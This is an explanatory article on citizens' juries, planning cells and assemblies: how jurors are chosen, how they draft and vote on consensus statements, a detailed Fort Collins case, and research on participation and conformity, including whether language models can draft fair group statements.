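# Citizens' juries, consensus statements and whether language models can write them fairly

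## What a citizens' jury is and what its consensus means

A citizens' jury is a small group of people, usually 12 to 24, selected by lot to study a public question. The jurors hear evidence from experts and interested parties, question them, deliberate for several days with a facilitator's help, and issue recommendations to the public body that asked the question. They present these recommendations in a joint text, although some of their initial disagreements usually remain. For most of the method's history, jurors and facilitators wrote this text themselves. Recently, researchers have also tried using a language model, a computer program that generates text, to draft it.

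### Origins and spread

Ned Crosby, an American political scientist, devised the citizens' jury in 1971 while writing a doctoral thesis on social ethics. According to *Ned Crosby, 1936-2022* (Gastil, 2022), Crosby had come to believe that a randomly selected body of citizens could answer moral questions of policy, such as those of the Vietnam War, better than a technocrat or a philosopher. In 1974 he ran the first jury and founded the Jefferson Center to refine the procedure. The center prefers 15 to 24 jurors, though it has worked with as few as 12, and a typical jury sits for three to six days. Organisers draw the jurors so that the group resembles its community in traits such as age, education, race and political affiliation. The jurors give their final recommendations in their own words, which is a difficult rule to follow if a language model writes the statement.

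Peter Dienel, a sociologist at the University of Wuppertal in Germany, had meanwhile arrived at almost the same design, which he called the planning cell. Crosby (2007), in *Peter C. Dienel*, dates the idea to 1969 or 1970 and the first planning cell to 1971. The two men learned of each other only in 1985, when Dienel wrote to Crosby. Dienel had worked on the planning staff of a state government, where the short-term thinking of politicians and officials shocked him. As Vergne (2005) describes in *Portrait of A Pioneer (English Version)*, a planning cell pays about 25 people to meet for four days. They work in small groups whose membership keeps changing, so that no opinion leader can become established. The participants draft a "citizen report", which the facilitators then edit, so people other than the participants have helped word the reports since the early days of the method.

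Pekkonen's *Citizens Juries* reports that by the mid-1990s organisers were using juries in countries including the United Kingdom, Australia, India, Canada and Brazil. Česnulaitytė's *Key trends*, a chapter of a study by the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries), counts 282 deliberative processes that public authorities in member countries commissioned between 1986 and October 2019. Of these, 115 were juries or similar panels, more than any other model. A later OECD count found 716 processes in 28 countries between 1979 and 2023, with more than 80,000 participants and a peak of 62 processes in 2021. DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens' capacities to deliberate?* puts the worldwide total above 1,000, including processes run by universities, museums and pension funds as well as governments.

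### How a citizens' jury differs from its relatives

A citizens' jury takes its name from the court jury, and like a court jury it gives ordinary people time, evidence and some protection from outside pressure. A court jury need not explain its verdict, but a citizens' jury must also supply the reasoning and evidence behind its decision. The newDemocracy Foundation's *Enabling National Initiatives to Take Democracy Beyond Elections* (2018) treats this as the main difference between the two. Jurors can settle a verdict by a show of hands, but they have to put their reasons into words, and people who agree on a conclusion may well disagree about the wording. A citizens' jury also normally advises rather than decides, so its text has to persuade officials who were not in the room.

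An opinion poll collects each person's answer separately, so nobody has to agree. The newDemocracy Foundation's *What is a Citizens' Jury?* contrasts a poll's four-minute telephone call with a jury's 40 hours of meetings in person. The deliberative poll, which the American political scientist James Fishkin developed in 1988, falls between the two. Participants learn and discuss as jurors do, but they finish by answering a second survey instead of writing a joint text.

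The consensus conference, which the Danish Board of Technology introduced in 1987, is closer to a jury. A small group of citizens questions a panel of experts and writes recommendations. The group usually has to reach consensus on these, and it marks the points where everyone agreed. A citizens' assembly applies the jury method to a larger group over more sessions. The first, in British Columbia in 2004, dealt with electoral reform. Assemblies most often decide on their recommendations by majority vote, and many add a minority report recording the view of those who disagreed.

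The averages below come from Česnulaitytė's *Models of representative deliberative processes*. Her average jury size is above the usual 12 to 24 people because she groups juries with Canadian and Australian panels, which tend to have 36 to 45.

| Method | People per group | Meeting days | What the group hands over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' jury or panel | 34 | 4.1 | Collective recommendations |
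| Planning cell | 24 | 3.2 | Citizens' report |
| Consensus conference | 16 | 4.0 | Recommendations, with points of full agreement marked |
| Citizens' assembly | 90 | 18.8 | Detailed recommendations, often with a minority report |
| Deliberative poll | 226 | 1.6 | Survey answers before and after discussion |

Usage is looser than the table suggests. In Britain, many recent "citizens' assemblies" have had the size and length of juries, probably because earlier, poorly regarded juries had given the older name, "citizens' jury", a bad reputation.

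### What people mean by consensus

Practitioners use "consensus" for several levels of agreement. The strictest is unanimity. A looser one is a supermajority, meaning agreement by a large share fixed in advance. The newDemocracy Foundation recommends 80% for its own juries, but reports that they seldom need to vote and are often unanimous. Groups that fall short of such a threshold may still present a joint result. IO+ reported that the Dutch National Citizens' Climate Council gave the cabinet and parliament 23 proposals, 13 of which had more than 75% support.

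Participants can also accept a proposal without favouring it, and facilitators often ask whether they can "live with it". In a speech archived on SayIt, an organiser describes a Taiwanese deliberation in which language models combined the ideas of participants in 45 separate rooms. More than 85% agreed that the resulting proposals were very good ideas, and the organiser says the rest could still live with them. The claim about the rest is the organiser's own interpretation, and such acceptance is hard to interpret anyway. In *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006) point out that parties to a mediation often accept a settlement only because they fear what would happen without one. Environmentalists may agree to "responsible development" because they expect the alternative to be irresponsible development, even though their first choice has not changed.

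Common ground is the content that participants accept as a shared basis for going on, even if they don't all believe all of it. The newDemocracy Foundation aims for a common ground position in its processes. A group may find plenty of common ground and still have nothing to recommend on the main point. Some practitioners accept that outcome. The research company Ipsos (2024) advises that a deliberative group may explore consensus but need not make it the goal.

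The remaining sense of consensus is the least familiar. John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer divide a person's position on a policy into a value, a belief about what the policy would do, and a preference for some course of action. People can agree on any of these. They can also agree on what their disagreement is about, which Dryzek and Niemeyer call meta-consensus. On values, this means recognising that the other side's values are legitimate, without agreeing on which should come first. On beliefs, it means accepting that a reasonable person could hold the disputed belief. On preferences, it means agreeing on which options are acceptable, or on how the options differ. Meta-consensus still rules out some values, beliefs and options, and Dryzek and Niemeyer do not claim that every meta-consensus is worth having.

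A jury that Niemeyer studied had consensus in this sense but not in others. In 2000 twelve people spent four days on the future of the Bloomfield Track, a rough road through World Heritage rainforest in the far north of Australia. Before and after deliberating they ranked five options: seal the road with bitumen, cover it with gravel, stabilise its steep slopes, leave it alone, or close it. At the start, no more than four jurors ranked the same option first. By the end, according to the rankings in *The Ends of Deliberation* (Niemeyer and Dryzek, 2007), seven jurors put closure first, three wanted the road left alone and two wanted the slopes stabilised. Seven of twelve is a majority, but it falls well short of unanimity and would fail an 80% rule. Yet no juror's position was hostile to either the community's need for access or the protection of the forest, and the group had come to see the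 real choice as between closing the road and keeping it open in any form.

It is unclear whether the five outvoted jurors could have lived with closure. Three ranked it second and two ranked it fourth out of five options, but a ranking does not measure how much a person minds an outcome.

The case also gives some idea of how much meta-consensus is worth. The jurors agreed on values before they met, which fits a long-standing finding in psychology that most people endorse the same basic values in the abstract. Four days of deliberation added the narrower view of the choice, though the evidence for this comes from a single group of twelve. A more formal measure, the share of jurors whose rankings fit a single line running from most road access to least, rose only from nine of the twelve to ten.

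### From opinions to an adopted text

However a group understands consensus, it has to get from many separate opinions to one text. Every method in the following sections does so by the same stages, whether people or programs do the work:

1. **Collect opinions.** Each participant says or writes what he or she thinks about the question, with reasons.
2. **Draft.** Someone, or something, writes a group statement, a text meant to express what the group holds in common.
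3. **Test the draft.** Participants rate how far they agree with it, which is their endorsement, or criticise it so that the drafter can revise it, which is a critique round.
4. **Choose.** If there are several drafts, the participants or a fixed rule select among them.
5. **Adopt.** The group accepts the text under its own rule for agreement. Only then does the group statement become a consensus statement.

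The newDemocracy Foundation guides facilitators through much the same stages: generating ideas, writing and review, testing draft recommendations, a final rewrite and final agreement. When people meet in person, the final rewrite tends to get merged into writing and review, because synthesising a group's thinking takes many hours and few juries have time to write the whole document several times. A program can write twenty versions during a short break, but the jury then needs a rule for choosing between them.

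A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Its developers set those numbers by training the network to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, across an enormous collection of text, and then train it further to follow instructions. To write, the model takes in some text, computes which fragments are likely to come next, adds one, and repeats. Language models are suited to drafting group statements because the input and output are both text. Organisers can give the model every participant's opinion at once and ask for a statement the group might agree on, then give it the participants' criticisms and ask for a revision. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine works along these lines. This process doesn't guarantee that each opinion carries equal weight, and fluent writing can make an omission harder to notice.

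Jurors may also lose something when somebody else sorts their ideas into themes. DemocracyNext quotes a facilitator who called this sorting "the heart of the process" and feared that handing it over would make the product worse.

### Three meanings of fair representation

A draft can be fair to the people behind it in different ways, and the Bloomfield jury's final split of seven, three and two shows how these differ. One kind of fairness requires only that every view appear. A report with one sentence each for closing the road, leaving it alone and stabilising it would meet that requirement, even though it gave two jurors as much space as seven.

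Someone who wants each view to get space in proportion to the number of jurors who hold it would object to that report. By that standard, closure should take up a little over half of the text. If the jury published a slate, a short list of statements chosen together to represent everyone, seven statements out of twelve should favour closure. In a text of three or four sentences, though, a drafter who aims for proportion may give the view of two jurors only half a line or leave it out.

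Fairness may instead require a text that nobody rejects. All twelve jurors could probably have accepted a statement that the forest and local access both matter and that the government must now decide whether to close the road, but it would have contained none of their recommendations. The seven who favoured closure could fairly complain that the statement left out the jury's main finding, and a minister would learn little from reading it.

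Whether an experimental result shows that a summary is unfair depends on the standard of fairness. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, asked participants whether their own view was a minority one, and scored how well summaries by several language models represented each opinion. Every model scored lower on the self-declared minority opinions than on the rest. If the summaries left out minority views altogether, the models failed the standard of including every view. But a strictly proportional summary would also produce some gap, since it gives less space to views that fewer people hold. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) says models should represent minority viewpoints faithfully even while they aggregate toward majority positions. Under that requirement, a summary has to mention the two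 jurors who wanted the slopes stabilised, but the requirement doesn't specify how much space their view should get.

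## How jurors turn their opinions into agreed recommendations

Before the jurors start writing, organisers decide whom to invite, what question to ask and which witnesses to call. Those decisions affect which views are represented, and so which views a consensus statement can contain. Once the jurors start work, organisers differ most in how much time they allow for rewriting and how many jurors must support the result.

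### Selecting the jurors

Organisers usually select jurors by lot in two stages. They first send invitations to a random sample of households. People willing to serve reply with details such as their age and address, and the organisers draw the jury at random from these volunteers, using quotas to make the group resemble the population. According to the newDemocracy Foundation, Toronto sent 10,000 letters in November 2017 to find members for a panel on city planning. More than 425 people applied, and the city drew 32 of them.

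The quotas normally apply to one trait at a time. In 2019 Madrid sent 30,000 letters to fill a citizens' panel of 49, with quotas for gender, five age groups and five areas of the city. Those traits combine in 50 ways, one more than the number of seats. The organisers could therefore match the city's share of women, or of young people, but not its share of young women from each area.

Quotas also cannot correct for traits nobody measured. Only about 4% of the Toronto letters produced an applicant, and people who volunteer for days of meetings probably care more about public affairs than people who don't. If one side of a debate is keener to volunteer, a jury could reach 80% agreement on something that divides the public evenly. One remedy is to add a quota for opinion on the topic itself, such as support for or opposition to European monetary union. This remedy comes from a condensed version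 of the Jefferson Center's handbook, published by UNU-CRIS, a research institute of the United Nations University.

### The question and the witnesses

The Jefferson Center calls the jury's question the "charge". Project staff draft it with the sponsor and revise it with an advisory committee of about 6 to 15 people who know the subject from different perspectives. UNU-CRIS recommends no more than three questions, including sub-questions. Jurors may decline to answer a question, or answer it differently, as long as they give detailed reasons.

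In most American citizens' juries, an advocate for each side chooses that side's witnesses. Jurors then hear a consistent case for and against, but they depend on how well each advocate chooses witnesses and presents the case. On less heated topics, the staff can pick a balanced set of experts instead. Either way, jurors' questions take up at least half of the scheduled time.

The newDemocracy Foundation prefers to keep speeches to three to five minutes and then have the speakers move between small tables about every ten minutes. In a large room, the first question tends to prompt similar ones, while several parallel conversations cover more topics. Jurors can also nominate speakers to fill gaps in what they have heard, and facilitators may ask pairs of jurors who disagree with each other to nominate speakers together.

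Danish panels have even more control over the evidence. They spend two weekends working out their key questions and choosing experts before the public conference begins. *Experts on public trial* (Blok, 2007), a study of a May 2003 conference on environmental economics, describes how a planning committee draws up the list of experts from which the citizens choose. The organisers therefore still influence whom the citizens hear, although the panel can ask for expertise that the list lacks.

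The newDemocracy Foundation advises against asking jurors to answer the question before they have heard any evidence. Someone who has already declared for or against a new airport may find it hard to change position, and the discussion can split into two camps. Any method that starts by collecting written opinions runs this risk if it collects them too early, whether people or language models do the drafting.

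### Collecting and grouping ideas

As in a planning cell, jurors do most of their work in small groups, usually of five or six, that are regularly reshuffled. To collect ideas, a facilitator may ask jurors to write silently for a few minutes, putting one idea on each card, or may go round the table and take one idea from each person. Both methods let quiet jurors contribute before more confident speakers have set the direction of the discussion.

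The jurors then put the cards on a wall, group similar ones and name each group. The newDemocracy Foundation wants jurors to do this sorting themselves, because it gives facilitators little opportunity to bias the result and jurors less reason to suspect them of it. Facilitators should also announce clearly when the last call for ideas is coming. A juror who misses it cannot propose ideas later, and the organisers may lose the group's trust.

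Merging similar ideas saves time but can change what they mean. Suppose jurors have written "cheaper bus fares", "later buses" and "a new route to the hospital" on three cards. They could replace these with "improve bus services", which hardly anyone would oppose, but a council could then claim to have followed the recommendation without doing any of the three.

Joining proposals with "and" keeps the detail but can reduce support. Suppose four people in a jury of 20 object to later buses and three others object to the new route. The proposals have 80% and 85% support separately, but if all seven vote against a text that combines them, it gets only 65%. A jury that requires 80% would adopt each proposal separately but reject the combined text.

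### Who holds the pen

In the newDemocracy Foundation's processes, jurors write the text themselves. Several small groups work in parallel, often in a shared online document, and each fills in a template with a recommendation of about two lines, the reasons for it and any supporting evidence. They write in bullet points, which are easy to add or delete as the group moves towards agreement. First drafts are usually rough, and the foundation finds that a clear report generally takes three rounds of writing, with breaks for jurors to read what the others have written. Facilitators keep mixing the writing groups so that a few enthusiasts don't control the final wording.

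The jurors can also ask the sponsor how it understands a draft and what carrying it out would involve. This helps catch recommendations that are unclear or outside the sponsor's powers, but it also gives the sponsor a chance to steer the jury. The foundation therefore allows such feedback only if the jurors request it or consent to it, and facilitators remind them that the report is theirs. According to DemocracyNext's *During the Assembly*, members should always have the final say over wording.

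At the Jefferson Center, staff play a larger part in producing the text. For a complicated task, such as designing a reform plan, jurors divide into groups that each take a section. Ideally, somebody types up each group's work so that the whole jury can see the proposed language during the discussion. Once the jurors agree on their conclusions, they receive a typed version and either endorse it or ask for changes. UNU-CRIS calls this last review essential. It is an important safeguard when someone other than a juror does the typing, because even a careful typist has to choose which of several spoken versions to record. Moderators are instructed to help jurors refine their statements without putting words in their mouths.

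A Danish panel has much less time. At the end of the second day of the public conference, it meets in private with a facilitator and a scribe and writes its report around the key questions. It presents the report the next day, when the experts may ask only for factual corrections. The writing often continues into the early hours, and UNU-CRIS warns that it is mentally and emotionally draining for the panel and the facilitator. Some organisers set a strict time limit instead.

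Drafters also have a harder task in the Danish format. According to *The Danish Consensus Conference* (2026), the panel must reach consensus through deliberation rather than majority voting or negotiation. A tired panel member could easily drop an objection at three in the morning that he or she would have kept after a week's break. It is hard to establish how often this happens, because Blok found that the panel's discussions are unrecorded and closed to outsiders. This privacy protects the panel from experts and lobbyists, but it also prevents readers from knowing whose sentences stayed in the final text. Health Canada, which included the consensus conference in a toolkit for public involvement, relaxed the Danish rule by not requiring a completely unanimous verdict.

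### Objections and the final vote

The newDemocracy Foundation discourages voting while jurors are still drafting, because people who have voted tend to defend their position. Facilitators instead ask whether each person can live with the text and would stand behind it as a fair reflection of the group's views. Anyone who objects must explain what would need to change. The group may then narrow the proposal, add a condition or split the text in two.

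Jurors formally vote on the recommendations after the last rewrite. The facilitator goes through them one at a time and asks for a show of hands, often by asking who *cannot* live with the text. If a recommendation is close to the threshold, small changes are still possible, but they must not alter its intent, so a juror who has already lost the argument on substance can expect little more than better wording.

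Large groups short of time sometimes have each table decide whether it supports a recommendation, and pass the text if most tables do. This can greatly reduce the share of jurors whose support is needed. With five tables of six people, each deciding by majority, four supporters at each of three tables are enough, which is 12 people out of 30, or 40%.

Organisers set different thresholds for agreement. DemocracyNext asks for 75% to 80%, close to the newDemocracy Foundation's 80%. Moderators trained by the Jefferson Center first try for consensus and, if that fails, choose a suitable form of voting, such as a silent ballot. In Culver City, California, each participant in a civic assembly had three votes to cast on priorities, and the report ranked 42 recommendations by support. Such a ranking shows what participants want most, but not whether the rest of the group could accept it.

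Much can depend on the threshold. In an invented example, twenty jurors are considering traffic in a town centre, and each may vote for as many texts as they like.

| Draft text | Votes in favour | Simple majority (11 needed) | 80% rule (16 needed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the high street to cars every day | 12 | Adopted | Not adopted |
| Close it on Saturdays for a one-year trial | 17 | Adopted | Adopted |
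| Publish air-quality readings every month | 20 | Adopted | Adopted |
| Build a second car park | 5 | Not adopted | Not adopted |

If a simple majority is enough, the jury recommends closing the street every day, and the Saturday trial becomes at most a first step. If a recommendation needs 80% support, the trial becomes the jury's main recommendation. Twelve of the 20 jurors wanted to go further, but a councillor who reads only the adopted text might think the jury was cautious. The higher threshold prevents a narrow majority from deciding for the whole jury, but it also lets any five jurors block a change, which favours mild proposals and the status quo.

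Requiring a supermajority instead of a majority may change the result for few of the proposals that reach a vote. According to the Scottish Government's *Citizens' Assembly of Scotland*, a majority of members supported 60 recommendations, and 58 of these had more than 75% support. Members had probably improved or abandoned most of the divisive proposals before the vote. The few that win a majority but not a supermajority can still be important, like the daily closure in the example.

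### When the group does not agree

Jurors who support a recommendation that has failed can ask for a minority report. The newDemocracy Foundation requires at least 10% of the group, and preferably more, to back each point, so that one determined person cannot use the report to publish their own views. The report must state clearly that it fell short of the required support.

In the invented jury, two people would be enough to meet the 10% rule. The 12 who wanted to close the street every day could also use it, even though they are a majority. A "minority report" may therefore contain the most popular answer to the main question, and readers need the vote count to tell. UNU-CRIS recommends that juries supply background such as votes and rankings of the options, and notes that sponsors often find this the most useful part.

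Oregon avoids the problem by letting panellists who disagree write separately. In its Citizens' Initiative Review, a panel of 18 to 24 registered voters studies a ballot measure for five days and writes a statement for the official voters' pamphlet. According to Gastil and Knobloch's *Evaluation Report to the Oregon State Legislature* (2010), supporters and opponents of the measure each wrote their own section in that year's reviews. A separate list of key findings contained only information that at least 14 panellists considered both relevant and accurate.

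Gastil and Knobloch's team observed both 2010 panels and studied the transcripts. They concluded that the statements included almost all of the main arguments from the discussions. This is encouraging, though it rests on the researchers' own judgement of two panels. According to Ballotpedia's *Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review Commission*, each statement can be up to 250 words long, and if the panel is unanimous, the opposing statement says that no panellist took that position. Three dissenters can therefore have as much space as the twenty people who disagree with them, which may help voters weigh both sides.

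### The Hughes Civic Assembly, from first ideas to adopted text

Fort Collins, Colorado, has published an unusually complete record of a final vote. In 2023 the city bought the site of the former Hughes Stadium, more than 164 acres, from Colorado State University. Voters had already had the land rezoned as public open land through a 2021 ballot measure. The city asked an assembly which use of the land, within the limits of that measure, would contribute most to the city's long-term vitality. The assembly had 20 members and met for four full days, so it was closer to a citizens' jury in size and length.

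Community guides gathered comments from other residents before the members of the Hughes Civic Assembly, whom the organisers called delegates, wrote their recommendations. The Center for Public Deliberation's *2025 Hughes Civic Assembly Community Guides Report* (2025) covers the conversations that 22 guides held in February and March 2025. These produced 242 surveys and a set of notes from a conversation with 25 people from the Native community. University researchers, rather than the delegates, sorted the comments by theme.

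The delegates met for 30 hours over four days, on 12 and 13 April and 3 and 4 May. According to meeting summaries on the website Govly, small groups ranked their ideas on the third day, and a preliminary vote followed. The delegates then consolidated their texts. The City of Fort Collins' *Hughes Civic Assembly* (2025) reports that 27 texts were still under discussion on the final day and that 19 delegates voted. A text needed 75% support, counting both "strongly agree" and "somewhat agree" votes. Staff wrote the headings and explanatory notes and corrected four spelling errors that software had found, but did not otherwise change the delegates' words.

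The table gives the full vote, with the texts shortened. The last five failed.

| Text | Strongly agree | Somewhat agree | Neutral / don't know | Disagree | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Concepts** | | | | | |
| Indigenous use of the site | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Minimise light pollution | 16 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Consult Indigenous groups at each step | 15 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 95% |
| Restore the land actively | 16 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 89% |
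| No off-leash dogs outside dog parks | 13 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 89% |
| Multi-use site | 12 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 89% |
| Take expert advice on placing structures | 10 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 89% |
| Features that restore natural habitat | 12 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 89% |
| Free educational signs and trails | 13 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 89% |
| Cultural and educational area, with emphasis on Indigenous voices | 14 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 79% |
| **Major uses** | | | | | |
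| Outdoor community spaces | 15 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 95% |
| Natural area on part of the site | 10 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 89% |
| Area for teaching Indigenous history | 15 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 89% |
| Multi-use centre, including a wildlife hospital | 14 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 79% |
| **Minor elements** | | | | | |
| Minimal evening lighting at structures | 13 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Consult Indigenous leaders about two cottonwood trees | 14 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
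| Dog waste stations | 11 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 89% |
| Multi-use trails | 10 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 89% |
| Expanded transit | 5 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 84% |
| Bus service | 4 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 79% |
| Accessibility | 9 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 79% |
| Trails to neighbouring natural areas | 12 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 79% |
| **Not adopted** | | | | | |
| Conservation, cultural and educational centre | 14 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 74% |
| Bike park on part of the site | 8 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 47% |
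| Consider keeping or moving sledding and disc golf | 6 | 2 | 10 | 1 | 42% |
| No permanent buildings | 4 | 1 | 2 | 12 | 26% |
| Single-use natural area | 1 | 2 | 0 | 16 | 16% |

One text shows the witnesses' influence directly. The delegates wrote that the land would not recover if the city left it alone, and they cited environmental groups they had heard from. Seventeen of the 19 agreed.

The percentages are shares of all 19 delegates, including those who left a question blank, so a blank or neutral vote had the same effect as a vote against. The bike park had nine supporters and one opponent but failed because nine delegates were neutral, while the multi-use centre passed with four opponents. The rule was meant to find proposals that people can live with, yet it rejected the one with fewer opponents. However, some of the neutral delegates may have been unwilling to object openly.

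The same ballots would have produced a longer or shorter report under different rules. An 80% threshold would have required 16 votes and removed five of the 22 adopted texts, including the multi-use centre. A simple majority of the 19 would have added the conservation centre, which failed by one vote. If the organisers had counted only votes for and against, the texts on the bike park and on sledding and disc golf would also have passed, for a total of 25.

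The wording and grouping of proposals also mattered. The two proposed centres overlapped heavily and their results differed by one vote, but only one became a recommendation. "Expanded transit" and "bus service" both passed, so the delegates had not merged every similar idea. The adopted report still includes a bike park, as a listed feature of the multi-use site. Seventeen delegates supported that text, nearly twice as many as supported the bike park by itself. They may have disliked the wording of the separate bike park proposal, or accepted a bike park as part of a package.

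The report prints the failed texts with their votes, but it contains no full minority report because the supporters of those texts did not add their reasons. Even the single-use natural area, with three supporters out of 19, would have met the newDemocracy Foundation's 10% requirement. The organisers added the list of failed texts and the detailed results five days after first releasing the report. Ideas that delegates dropped before the final day do not appear in it, so the published votes cover only what remained after much of the merging.

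Another American assembly shows the difference between broad and strong support. The Deschutes Civic Assembly (2024) in Oregon ranked its recommendations on youth homelessness by giving two points for strong agreement, one for mild agreement, none for a neutral vote and minus one for disagreement. It also required 75% of voting delegates to agree. Recommendation 22 scored higher than recommendation 23 but missed the threshold, so the delegates' report skips from 21 to 23. For example, if 22 delegates voted and ten agreed strongly, six agreed mildly, four were neutral and two disagreed, a recommendation would score 24 points, one more than recommendation 23, but have only 73% support.

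### Delivery to the sponsor

Jurors normally present the report in person to the body that commissioned it. The newDemocracy Foundation suggests that the group choose no more than three speakers, and that the decision-makers later respond to each recommendation. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Public Participation Guide* requires a sponsor to follow the recommendations or explain why not. It says that in most cases the sponsoring agency agrees in advance to implement whatever the jury decides. That seems too strong as a general description, because many sponsors promise only to consider the recommendations and respond to them.

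Ireland's 99-member assembly on biodiversity loss received two such responses. In *Reflections from the Chair*, Ni Shuilleabhain (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee supported all of the assembly's recommendations. The government replied in 2024, the year after the assembly's last session, and supported all but ten.

In Fort Collins, delegates and staff presented the Hughes report to the city council on 27 May 2025. Voters approved the assembly's recommendations that November, according to the City of Fort Collins' *City Manager's Quarterly Report*. City staff began planning in April 2026 and expect to finish a framework plan in early 2027. They will have to decide what the delegates meant by "multi-use" and whether the site should include a bike park, which passed in one text and failed in another.

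## Whose views survive when people write the text

To judge a language model's draft, we need to know how much of what jurors think is lost when they write the text themselves. We cannot learn this from final votes like those in Fort Collins, because they leave out ideas that never reached the ballot. Researchers have therefore recorded deliberating groups to find out who speaks and who persuades. In one assembly, they followed individual suggestions from the first conversations to the final ballot.

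### Who speaks

In *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012) tested whether a group's decision rule changes how much men and women talk. They recruited 470 people at two US sites and formed 94 groups of five. The researchers randomly assigned how many women each group had and whether it decided by majority or unanimously. Each group had to choose the most just way to share money its members would later earn by correcting spelling errors. Discussions lasted 25 minutes on average, and the researchers timed each speaker from a separate audio track.

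If everyone had spoken equally, each person would have used 20% of the time. The table gives the actual shares in mixed groups.

| Women in the group | Majority rule: each man | Majority rule: each woman | Unanimity: each man | Unanimity: each woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.8% | 13.0% | 20.5% | 17.9% |
| 2 | 22.2% | 16.6% | 21.6% | 17.6% |
| 3 | 25.5% | 16.3% | 24.0% | 17.3% |
| 4 | 18.3% | 20.4% | 28.9% | 17.8% |

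Under majority rule, a lone woman spoke about 60% as much as each of the men. Under unanimity she spoke close to an equal share, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. Karpowitz and his colleagues reason that a unanimous group needs every vote, so people who are outnumbered expect others to listen. But unanimity also helped lone men, who spoke far more than their share, so the rule hurt women in groups where there were many of them. Groups with three women fit this account less well, because men spoke much more than women under both rules.

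After the discussion, each member privately named the most influential person in the group. Where women were outnumbered, a woman came first in 13% of the majority-rule groups and 25% of the unanimous ones. Where women outnumbered men, the figures were 73% and 53%. Speaking time explained a little over half of the joint effect of the rule and the number of women on influence. Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant report in *Gender Inequality in Deliberation* that when a majority-rule group had few women, the interruptions those women received were negative on balance, and the women then rated themselves, and were rated by others, as less influential.

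The experiment is an imperfect guide to citizens' juries. Its discussions were short and had no moderator, all its participants were white, and each combination of rule and gender mix had only six to ten groups. It also did not test the 75% to 80% thresholds that many organisers use. In a group of five, an 80% rule lets four people outvote the fifth, so a lone woman would not have the veto that unanimity gives her.

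Evidence from real assemblies is more encouraging. *Women’s voices in a deliberative assembly* (2021) examines Ireland's Convention on the Constitution, which brought together politicians and randomly selected citizens between 2012 and 2014. Its organisers had planned for gender inclusion, and women took part more than men in the facilitated small groups. The number of women at the table made no difference. OIDP, an international network on participatory democracy, says that women in Scotland's national assembly at first volunteered less often to report back to the full assembly, but that facilitators and organisers helped to even this out. Good facilitation may explain the contrast with the laboratory findings, although neither assembly compared groups with and without it.

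Gender is only one source of inequality. The Scottish Government's research report on the same assembly describes members who said nothing for entire sessions, while a few people dominated some discussions. Those who spoke most often also spoke at greater length, and longer contributions tended to contain better reasons. Yet no more than 5% of members in any weekend said they had not felt included or respected. Some quiet members were listening closely, and one contributed in writing and drawings instead. Members can therefore report high satisfaction even when a drafter who relies on the discussion has heard almost nothing from some of them.

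### Conformity and persuasion

Unequal speaking time matters more because listeners don't always judge arguments on their merits. Sunstein's *On a danger of deliberative democracy* warns of group polarisation, in which people who already lean one way become more extreme after talking to each other. Members may also converge just to avoid disagreement, or defer to those with higher social status.

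Deliberative polls provide the largest test of these fears, with data from 21 polls, 372 small groups and 5,736 participants. Participants gave their opinions before and after the discussions, on scales that the analysts converted to run from 0 to 1. For each group and issue, they calculated three quantities:

- homogenisation = s₁ − s₂
- polarisation = S × (m₂ − m₁)
- domination = R × (m₂ − m₁)

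Here s is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out opinions are, and m is the group's average opinion. The numbers 1 and 2 mean before and after. S is 1 if the group started above the midpoint of the scale and −1 if it started below. R is 1 if the socially advantaged members started above the group's average and −1 if they started below. If a group's average moves from 0.60 to 0.65 and its men started at 0.70, polarisation and domination by men are both 0.05.

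Opinions drew closer together in 59.5% of the 2,601 combinations of group and issue, but by an average of only 0.013. Groups moved towards the nearer extreme in 45.4% of cases, and towards the starting position of men, or of better-educated or richer members, in 45% to 49%. The typical participant moved by about a fifth of the scale, so people had not simply clung to their opinions.

These results and the laboratory finding that men talk more and gain more influence can both be true, because the experiment measured speech and reputation while the polls measured opinions. A talkative person may impress a group without persuading it. The conditions also differed. Deliberative polls supply balanced briefing materials and moderators, discourage participants from announcing which policy they favour, and never require a joint decision. The analysts, who included the method's inventor, think these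 features help explain why they found so little conformity. A jury has to agree on a text, which gives its members a reason to go along with an emerging majority, so the reassuring figures may not apply to juries.

*Citizen Deliberation on Nuclear Power* (2010) reports a Finnish experiment that tested this difference directly. In November 2006, 135 people met to discuss whether Finland should build a sixth nuclear power plant. Some small groups, chosen at random, decided by secret ballot, and the others wrote a common statement. Grönlund, Setälä and Herne found no systematic difference in social pressure or in how opinions changed, and people in the groups that wrote a statement learned more. So writing together need not increase conformity, at least when the discussion is well run. Both kinds of group had moderators and discussion rules. But with only 135 participants, the experiment could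 easily have missed a modest effect.

Measures of spread also don't show whether people changed places. Three people might rate a proposal 2, 5 and 8 out of 10. If they move to 4, 5 and 6, they have converged without changing their order. If they move to 6, 5 and 4, the spread is the same, but the former sceptic is now the strongest supporter. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) measure this difference with Kendall's rank correlation. Leaving ties aside, τ = (C − D) / (C + D), where C is the number of pairs of people who keep their order and D is the number who swap. τ is 1 for the first shift and −1 for the second.

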